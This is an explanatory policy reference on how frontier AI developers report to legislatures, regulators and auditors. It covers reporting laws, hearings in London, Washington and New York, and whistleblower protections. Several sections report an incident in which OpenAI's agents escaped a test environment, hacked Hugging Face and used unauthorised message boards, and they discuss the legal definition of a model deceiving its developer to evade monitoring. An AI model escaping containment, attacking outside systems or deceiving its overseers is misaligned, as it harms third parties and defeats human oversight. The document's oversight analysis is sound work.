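# Verified reporting by frontier AI developers to legislatures and auditors

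## What do lawmakers and auditors need to know, and who holds the evidence?

In verified reporting, the companies that build the most capable AI systems tell public bodies how they tested those systems, where they are used and what has gone wrong, and someone outside the company then checks what they report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta already publish a good deal about their models. Most of the evidence behind those publications stays inside the companies: test logs, records of computing use, notes of release decisions and the models themselves.

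*Trust but Verify*, a study of California's AI law for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), points out that the companies also hold much of the technical expertise. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who may lock in ineffective rules if they act early or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. California responds by making companies produce more evidence now, so that later laws can draw on it.

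The idea of verifying developers' claims predates the laws. In 2020, OpenAI and outside co-authors asked how users, regulators and academics could do this, and proposed ten mechanisms, including third-party auditing, audit trails and incident sharing. A working group set up by California's governor based its principles in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on "trust but verify", a concept TIME traced to Cold War arms control treaties. The group did not think that publishing more information would be enough. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, quotes the group's reasoning that tobacco companies distorted public understanding even though evidence was available, so somebody independent has to validate an industry's claims.

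### The path from developer to legislature

The developer trains a model and decides when to release it. An evaluator outside the company tests the model. Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A regulator enforces legal duties. California's Office of Emergency Services and the European Commission's AI Office, for example, receive incident reports. British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a September 2026 statement by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. An auditor examines a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The legislature makes law and questions ministers, and the public uses the systems and bears the risk.

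Evaluators and auditors do overlapping work, and some organisations both evaluate and audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination that can draw on both.

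Information usually passes from the developer to an evaluator or regulator, then to a minister, and last to the legislature and the public. Each party chooses what to pass on, and the developer chooses first. Brundage and colleagues complain that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Even when outsiders get access, the developer can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Several of these critics work for organizations that carry out assessments, so they have an interest in more assessments being done, but events in 2026 support their criticisms.

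In July OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that members of Congress sent 23 questions and got a partial answer without the logs. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), who led the request, called the response insufficient. OpenAI had let outside investigators in, but in a follow-up letter Casar's office objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked" investigators is no substitute for public release. His office added that the investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. CyberScoop reported that Senator Josh Hawley also accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its technical report. Congress cannot determine whether that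 accusation is true without the logs.

Evidence may also reach the government but not lawmakers. In January 2026 a British MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models of four named developers before release. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The chair of the Business and Trade Committee wrote to AISI's director to protest that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister chose passages from an AISI letter warning that AI capabilities could outrun human control, and read them to MPs (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*).

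Some of the loss is deliberate. Starting in 2027, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the law that Singer and colleagues study, requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the state legislature a yearly report on incidents. According to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, that report must be anonymised and aggregated (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Officials may also forward individual incident reports, but they must first weigh trade secrets and security.

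### Basic terms

SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute, the number of elementary calculations, or operations, used to train it. A model qualifies if it took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold if no capacity were lost in working together. A developer above the threshold is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates have combined annual revenue of more than $500 million.

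Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability because it relates more directly to risk than compute does. Under their definition, a general-purpose system counts if it performs no more than a year behind the best. Compute has the practical advantage that a company can estimate it before training begins, but outsiders depend on the company's own records for the figure. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it recommends updates to the law's definition, to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who falls under it.

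Safety testing means experiments that measure what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what safeguards a model needs. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

A model's deployment status is the stage it has reached: training, internal use, release to selected customers, or general availability. The developer may pause or withdraw it at any point. Some legal duties depend on this status. Under SB 53, a model counts as deployed only when a third party can use it for something other than developing or evaluating it. Even months of heavy internal use therefore don't trigger the public report that must accompany a release, although large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from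 internal use. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but The Next Web considers it unsettled whether that duty covers the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI describes the model behind it as internal and never placed on the market.

Withdrawing a model may not stop it from running. OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs in October 2026 that they could not always switch off a model hosted by another company, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

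### Six kinds of claim

Developers' statements about safety mostly fall into six kinds, and each needs different evidence. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | "The model failed our virus-design test." | The questions, scoring rules and full logs, plus a repeat of the test by an outsider on the same version |
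| Coverage of testing | "We tested for every severe risk in our framework." | A dated list of planned tests against completed ones, with the model version, tools and time for each |
| Strength of a safeguard | "Our filters block requests for help with weapons." | Outside attempts to defeat the filters, including the successful ones, and proof that customers get the same filters |
| Deployment status | "We have not released this model." | Records of computing use, access logs, and lists of customers and outside hosts |
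| Incident | "Our agents reached one outside company and we stopped them." | Original logs, a timeline, interviews with staff and the affected company's own account |
| Compliance with the company's own framework | "We followed our framework when we approved the release." | The version of the framework in force, the decision records, any exceptions, and interviews with the people who signed |

A single statement can include several of these claims. At a hearing in October 2026, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. That is a claim about both deployment status and a test result. He offered it as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, but it would be stronger evidence if MPs knew which tests the model failed, by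 how much, and whether OpenAI's staff still use it.

A test's results are particularly easy to confuse with its coverage. "We found no dangerous capability" may be true even if the test was short and undemanding. Brundage and colleagues therefore include the limits of the testing in their sample conclusion for a basic audit, which reports no sign of reliable help for novel cyberattacks in three weeks of testing through the interface that customers use.

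### Five degrees of confirmation

Suppose a developer announces, "We tested the model for biological misuse before release." How much a reader should believe this claim depends on what supports it. The five degrees of support below run from weakest to strongest. This ordering is specific to this reference and isn't prescribed by any law or standard, though it draws partly on the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues.

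1. An unsupported statement. The sentence appears in a blog post. Readers learn that the company is willing to make the claim, and nothing about which version it tested, who did the testing or what counted as misuse.

2. A statement with legal penalties for falsehood. The company repeats the sentence in a document that SB 53 covers, where a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can cost a large developer up to $1 million. Or an executive repeats it under oath, as company representatives had to testify at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 that ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026) covered. Lying now carries a price. It is a modest one, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the fine, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Nobody outside has looked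 at the test yet, and an afternoon's testing might make the sentence true.

3. Outside review of documents. A reviewer reads the test plan, the results and the release approval. She may discover that the company tested an earlier version, or that the test finished a week after release. She will probably not discover a test that the company ran and left out of the file.

4. Independent testing. An outside evaluator puts its own questions about biological misuse to the model. This is much better evidence of what the model can do, but it does not strictly confirm the sentence, which was about what the company did. For that the evaluator has to repeat a sample of the company's own tests and compare the results. It also has to check that the model it received is the one that customers use. Brundage and colleagues include both steps in their second assurance level.

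5. Continuing access. An evaluator with a standing place inside the company sees the test take place, sees the release decision, and notices when a later update makes the result out of date. This is the only degree at which someone independent observes the "before" in "before release" directly. It still falls short of certainty. Brundage and colleagues reserve the power to rule out material deception for their highest assurance level, which they judged not yet feasible in January 2026.

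The order is a rough guide. A thorough document review can reveal more than a shallow test, and a company can sign a legally binding statement while evaluators work inside it. A later section discusses how much access an auditor needs to reach a sound conclusion.

### Why a legislature and an auditor need different things

An auditor has to give a defensible yes or no to a narrow question. For the invented claim, the question might be whether the company ran every biological test listed in its framework on the released version before the release date, and whether it reported the results accurately. The auditor needs raw material, including logs, decision records, access to the model and time with staff. Much of this material should never reach a public hearing, since a detailed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could itself help someone build one.

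A legislature has to decide whether the law is adequate and whether ministers are doing their job. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, the chair of the science committee asked the AI minister, in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), which reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether they are adequate, how confident the government is in developers' testing before release, and whether voluntary commitments still suffice. The business committee had similar questions for the four developers. According to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*, MPs wanted to establish whether independent testing before release should be compulsory and whether companies would accept mandatory incident reports.

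Lawmakers cannot answer questions like these from log files. They need comparisons across companies, a plain statement of what nobody has checked, and a clear account of who could have stopped a release. That account was perhaps the most useful thing the business committee obtained in October. AISI's director told the committee that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models, and a senior Cabinet Office official confirmed that the whole regime is voluntary for now, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

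The committee's later report divides the work similarly. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the proposed roles: ministers should decide what risks society accepts, AISI should supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator should enforce the result. The committee also found that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. An auditor could therefore correctly confirm that a company had fully followed its framework even if that framework was lax, and a legislature that received only the auditor's conclusion would not learn of the laxity.

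## How can a legislative committee get answers from an AI developer?

To learn more than a company chooses to publish, a committee can invite the company to answer questions, order it to answer, or hear from former employees. Legislators in London, Washington and New York tried all of these in the autumn of 2026, many of them in response to the Hugging Face attack. The legislators attracted a lot of attention but obtained rather little. A reasonable test of such an effort is whether it produces a new fact, a document or a commitment that someone outside the company can check.

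### Invitation

Committees get most of their evidence by invitation. The chair sends a company a list of questions with a deadline, and usually publishes the letter and the reply. In September 2025, the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to Google Cloud and other AI providers about the use of AI in finance. She gave them two weeks to reply and told them she would publish their answers (Hillier, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*). The committee released the replies on 9 October (Treasury Committee, 2025). Publication is useful because competitors, academics and former staff can read the answers and contradict them.

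The company still decides what goes into the answer. In 2025 TikTok put more than 400 London jobs at risk while shifting more of its content moderation to AI, and the Commons science committee asked how it would protect users. TikTok replied that its own analysis showed a positive effect on safety, but it did not share the data or the risk assessment behind that claim, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, complained that the company had offered no credible data. TikTok disputed this, citing its quarterly statistics. The exchange mostly failed the test above, though TikTok had confirmed in writing that an analysis existed, so the committee knew what to ask for next.

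### Compulsion in the UK

A House of Commons select committee can back an invitation with an order, because the House allows it to "send for persons, papers and records". This power can work well when the person is in the country. In November 2018 the Commons committee for digital affairs wanted internal Facebook papers that a Californian court had sealed. Ted Kramer, the founder of a software company that was suing Facebook, had access to them and was in London on business. The committee sent the serjeant at arms, the official who enforces the House's orders, to his hotel, and published the papers the following month. Mark Zuckerberg, who stayed in California, declined the same committee's repeated requests to appear and suffered no penalty.

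A UK parliamentary committee's order has no force abroad, so it cannot compel a chief executive in San Francisco to attend or hand over logs stored there, where most of the evidence about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is held. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London, so a committee can reach many of its people and probably many of its documents. A Commons committee also cannot order a member of the House of Lords to attend, such as Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe.

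A witness who refuses to give evidence to a House of Commons committee has little prospect of being punished. The committee has to ask the whole House to declare a contempt, and the House has not fined anyone since 1666. In April 2019 it formally admonished Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, for refusing to give evidence, and he became the Prime Minister's chief adviser that July. Committees can also take evidence on oath, which exposes a lying witness to prosecution for perjury, but they seldom do.

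### Compulsion in the US

Congress has stronger tools, and most frontier developers are in its jurisdiction. A committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. Many committees routinely swear in their witnesses, as one did at a June 2026 hearing transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Lying under oath is a crime, and so is knowingly giving a false written answer to a committee's investigation, even without an oath.

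If someone defies a subpoena, the full House or Senate can vote to hold that person in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department. The department then decides whether to prosecute, and a conviction can bring up to a year in prison. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in 2024 for defying a House committee. Congress can also ask a court to order compliance, but a company with good lawyers can draw out the case for a long time.

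The main weakness is political, because a subpoena generally needs the agreement of the chair or a majority of the committee. Members of the minority party can only write letters. In October 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat in a Republican-led Senate, asked SpaceX for records about restrictions on satellite services that Ukrainian forces use. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Senate NVIDIA Hearing as 'Fake'* (2026) reports that SpaceX replied on 16 November and that Blumenthal complained it had produced none of the records he wanted. He wrote again, set a new deadline of 4 January 2027, and warned of unspecified "alternative measures". The case did not concern AI models, but it shows how little pressure a letter puts on a company.

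### The UK hearing of 13 October 2026

Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (called the Business and Trade Committee in its letters of early September) wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on 22 September with ten questions. According to Infobae, the subjects include compulsory safety testing, AISI's access to models and training data, and whether the executives who approve a release should be personally responsible for it.

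The companies had until 29 September to say whether they would send anyone, and the committee also wanted written answers before the hearing. The letters were invitations, though LBC described the companies as both summoned and invited. A summons would not have let them choose whether to attend.

Written replies from four companies to the same ten questions would let a reader see which questions each company had avoided. The Treasury Committee had published its own set of replies about three weeks after asking. But the accounts of the hearing in Infobae, LBC and TVN24 quote only the witnesses' spoken testimony.

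All four companies came, along with four former employees and several senior officials. The companies disagreed on whether Britain needs binding rules. Booth-Smith said rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI thought some elements should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting, and he supported an international convention. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind would not endorse a legal framework when MPs asked him directly, and said the company's priority was standards. Rob Sherman of Meta observed that Britain already has sector regulators.

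Byrne told Wired that he wanted to expose these differences and to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. He did expose the differences, which are useful to anyone drafting a bill. But a company's opinion about legislation is not evidence about its models.

The companies said less about the models themselves. The Wall Street Journal had reported in September that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so Duff Gordon's account of that decision added only a brief reason. Booth-Smith told MPs that Anthropic's Mythos model had been finding "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month", LBC reported. An outsider checking that figure would need to know which software Anthropic had searched and how many of the flaws the software's owners had confirmed.

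The companies came closest to a commitment when they discussed what they would do if AISI or the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ warned them that a model was dangerous. According to TVN24, Duff Gordon said that OpenAI would look into the warning immediately, and that it could halt training or deployment if it controlled the model. Booth-Smith went a little further and said that Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence.

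Both answers leave the company to judge the evidence. A warning from an intelligence agency would also probably be secret, so the public couldn't tell whether the company had kept its word. MPs could have made the promise checkable by asking each company to tell the committee, in confidence if necessary, about every such warning it received and what it did next.

The officials were more direct. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, admitted that the institute has no veto over releases. This was already known, but anyone can check it against the law.

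On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the other committees, that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (LBC covered the session). The centre can confirm or correct this claim. A British committee may well learn more from officials in London who have seen a developer's evidence than from the developer's policy staff, if the officials are willing to talk.

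The hearing influenced policy, since the committee went on to recommend an AI safety bill, but it did poorly at getting information from the companies. Duff Gordon's remark about GPT-6.1 Astra was the obvious opening. MPs could have asked whether AISI had seen the test results and on what date OpenAI would send them to the committee.

### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October, eight days before the London hearing, the New York City Council questioned four of the same companies under oath. The whole council took part, which CBS News called rare in *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*. The council was considering ten AI bills. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed in advance to testify. Stan (2026) reported on 29 September, in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had not agreed and that the council had subpoenaed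 it.

The subpoena did not produce a witness. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that the company sent a letter saying it wanted to work with the city but would not attend. The hearing went ahead without the company, and the city is now taking legal action. The prospect of a subpoena may have helped persuade the other four companies to come, but only they can know.

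Julie Menin, the council's Speaker, asked each company to commit not to release a model that had failed an internal test or a test by outsiders the company had not chosen. This was a better question than most of those asked in London because such a promise can be checked. If a failed test later came to light, anyone could compare its date with the release date.

None of the answers ABC Color reported was a yes. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said the company would not release models it did not consider safe, which leaves the decision with OpenAI. She added that OpenAI had delayed releases before to strengthen safeguards and would do so again. Logan Graham of Anthropic called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of the process, but that does not commit Anthropic to abide by the result.

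The witnesses also differed on whether a developer can measure catastrophic risk. Graham said that Anthropic publishes reports explaining how likely it thinks certain threats are. Google's Alice Friend said that there is no scientific basis rigorous enough for putting precise probabilities on some catastrophic risks. Shane Cahill of Meta, asked about quantifying the risks, did not want to be imprecise. A council member can check Graham's statement by reading the public reports to see whether they give likelihoods and what supports them.

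The oath had limited effect because it deters false statements of fact, and the witnesses mostly offered intentions and opinions, which are very hard to prosecute. The oath would have mattered more if Menin had asked whether any model then on sale had failed one of its developer's own tests. A witness would have had to answer yes or no, or admit to not knowing.

### Senator Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI

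On 9 September, Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, sent OpenAI a six-page letter about the Hugging Face attack. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records of how it handles rogue AI activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. No report of the letter mentions a subpoena. OpenAI would have taken a legal risk by lying to him, but not by answering late or vaguely.

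According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), Hawley asked OpenAI for every incident since its founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment, a public server or another outside system. This was a very good question because any organisation that has suffered an intrusion can say whether its own case is missing from the list.

Hawley's main accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. He based it on an assessment by Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models with the companies' cooperation. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the assessment did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. The reviewers did not look at OpenAI's own investigation, and they mostly examined activity between 7 and 13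 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

Hawley objected that the reviewers could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity. His main accusation may be right, but only dated internal records, such as alerts and staff messages, could settle it. A subpoena is the appropriate way to get those records.

The subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, one day before OpenAI's documents were due, so senators had to ask their questions without them. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) names METR's president, Chris Painter, as a witness but names nobody from OpenAI. Painter explained that agents take too many actions, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. His testimony was informed evidence about the whole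 industry, but it did not supply the facts missing from the record of the attack.

The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Hawley used it to argue for legislation, and MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes his proposal to make companies liable when they design agents recklessly. Liability could eventually bring out evidence, since plaintiffs can demand internal documents from the companies they sue. But Hawley could propose it without knowing what happened in July, which his inquiry had not yet established.

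AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly told the senators it had already investigated and published a detailed report. House Democrats had received a similar response after Representative Greg Casar's office asked for the incident logs in August. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that the company provided some of the logs on 31 August, a week late. According to the follow-up letter from Casar's office, OpenAI's reply cited a conference talk, a blog post, the METR and Redwood work and technical reports.

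The two accounts differ over the logs, but both indicate that Congress did not get all of them. According to The Next Web, OpenAI did tell the House members something new, that it was building an automated way to shut down its agents. That claim can be checked once someone attaches a date to it. So on the public record, House members who could not issue a subpoena had obtained at least as much by letter as the Senate had through its formal inquiry.

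Other senators wrote to OpenAI in the same week. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its failures and had made its newest model harder to audit. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. His request is more practical than most of the letters because those agencies employ people who can read the logs.

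Prosecutors can go further. At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. A spokesperson said OpenAI looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If the company complies, Bonta's investigators may soon know more about the attack than Congress does. They have no general duty to share what they learn, so legislators may have to wait for a lawsuit or a settlement to find out.

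### What insiders can add

Former employees who have read a company's internal documents can tell a committee what to ask for. A company can answer a broad question about safety with a link to its blog, but that is much harder when the committee asks for a particular risk memo by title and date. Insiders may also know about a test that the company ran and never reported.

The testimony in the autumn of 2026 was more general than that. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the four former employees in London questioned the industry's safety culture and said that commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives discourage staff from speaking up. In New York the best-known witness was Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic and had just resigned from Anthropic. He told the council that AI systems would soon be able to do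 the research that improves them. He is well placed to make this forecast, but it remains uncertain. The reports of the two hearings do not mention witnesses handing over any documents.

A committee could check what the London witnesses told MPs about contracts by asking every developer for its standard departure agreement and comparing them. OpenAI's agreement caused a scandal in May 2024, when Vox reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then abandoned the practice. Even without such a threat, former employees have a financial reason to stay silent. Researchers receive much of their pay in shares, so testimony that damages the company may also reduce the value of their own savings.

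A witness cannot be sued in a British court for what she tells a select committee, and an Act of 1892 makes it a crime to punish her for it. This protection, like the committee's other powers, is weaker abroad. For example, Parliament cannot restore shares that an employer in California has cancelled. The committee listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers among the weaknesses it wants ministers to fix.

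The main protections elsewhere, in force or proposed, differ in whom they cover and whom a worker may tell.

| Law | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority to investigate |
| The EU whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of that act | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and job applicants | Their employer, public authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |
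| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 | Employees and contractors | Their employer, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

SB 53 protects reports of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But its definition of a protected employee excludes most of a company's staff, and its list of recipients for protected reports does not include legislatures.

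An older Californian labour law protects people who testify before a public body if they reasonably believe they are revealing a violation of the law. A safety researcher or an engineer on another team who wants to tell a committee that a release was legal but reckless could therefore have no protection under either law.

The EU directive covers far more people and overrides confidentiality agreements when a worker reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. But it protects fewer kinds of disclosure, because the worker must be reporting conduct that breaks EU rules or defeats their purpose. A worker who goes public must usually have reported to an authority first and received no proper response, unless the danger is imminent. A researcher who went straight to a televised hearing might not be protected.

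Grassley's bill would suit legislators best. It names Congress as a recipient of workers' reports, covers dangers to public safety as well as violations of law, and would stop employers from using contracts to make workers waive their whistleblower protections.

American committees sometimes issue what their staff call a "friendly subpoena" to a witness who already wants to talk. The witness can then tell her former employer that she had no choice, and a confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse her from complying.

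## What must developers report by law, and who receives it?

A committee can only ask for documents it knows or suspects exist. Reporting laws require a developer to produce certain documents on a schedule, whether or not anyone asks. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws. California's and the EU's are in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties in Illinois begin in stages in 2027 and 2028.

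The three American laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) came first. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adopt its compute and revenue thresholds. New York adds a specialist office and shorter deadlines, and Illinois adds an outside audit. The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold, and it lets a public authority test the model itself.

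| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties in force since August 2025; Commission's powers since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | As California | As California | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates |
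| What they report | Safety framework, release report, summaries of risk from internal use, incidents | As California, plus owners and contacts | As New York, plus a yearly audit | Existence of the model, framework, Model Report, serious incidents |
| Deadline | Release report by release; internal-use summaries every three months; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | As California, but incidents in 72 hours | As New York; audit report within 30 days of receiving it | Notice in two weeks; Model Report by release; incidents in 2 to 15 days |
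| Recipient | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the emergency management agency and attorney general | The AI Office and, for some incidents, national authorities |
| Who checks | The office reviews incident reports; the attorney general can sue | The office reviews incident reports; the attorney general can sue | A private auditor, except for incident reports; the attorney general can sue | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
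| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What reaches a legislature | Yearly anonymised report on incidents, from 2027 | The same with recommendations, from 2028 | The same with recommendations, by 1 January 2029 | Periodic reviews of the law, without incident reports |

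### What California makes developers publish

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply above them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one. New York's version requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which might make a vague answer harder to defend in court.

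Neither state sets the thresholds or the safeguards. A developer could write that it rarely uses outside assessors and still comply. However, it risks a fine if it breaks its own rules, which makes the framework worth reading but also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it loose.

A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A company could therefore relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and justify the change afterwards.

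The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains the same information.

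These are summaries, so readers see only the company's account of its tests. A company could validly report that outside evaluators took no part. It must report again when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but it explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. If the framework sets a high threshold, a developer could change a model a good deal through small updates every few weeks without owing a new report.

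### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses "another reasonable schedule" and tells the office in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state agency must agree to any other schedule.

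These summaries may be the most valuable documents the state laws produce. Officials can learn from them about a dangerous model before its release, and the summaries cover the setting in which a company's agents have the most access to its systems. They are confidential, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know.

The word "any" weakens the duty, because the developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and the law leaves their depth and frequency to the framework. An official who receives a reassuring summary has no right under SB 53 to see the underlying material.

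### Which incidents count, and how fast must a company report them?

All three states define a critical safety incident the same way. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers loss of control of a model, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights, if someone is killed or injured as a result. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model.) Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

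If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53's reporting rules. The law's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, which includes a theft that causes damage to or loss of property.

The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, so the clause on deception is the most likely to apply. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived the company or merely escaped, whether the test was designed to provoke that behaviour, and whether the attack showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Under each of these laws, the developer makes that judgement first. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot request them to see how a company decided.

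California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), treats as a marked departure from the Californian law. The states also start the clock at different points, which may matter as much as the number of days. In Illinois it starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same test alongside a formal determination by the company. A company that spent a month investigating could more easily argue in California that it discovered the incident only at the end.

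If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to report it within 24 hours. The report must go to an appropriate authority, such as the police, but not necessarily to the office that collects ordinary reports.

On California's form, a company must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It doesn't have to provide logs, a cause or a remedy. If it learns more later, it may amend its report but doesn't have to. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand more information. The attorney general, who alone can sue for a penalty, has separate investigative powers, which Rob Bonta used to subpoena OpenAI in September.

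The California and Illinois acts require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their penalty clauses apply only to large ones. A company that trained a model above the compute threshold but earned only $400 million would have to report a disaster, but would face no fine under either act for failing to do so.

### New York's office and the two registers

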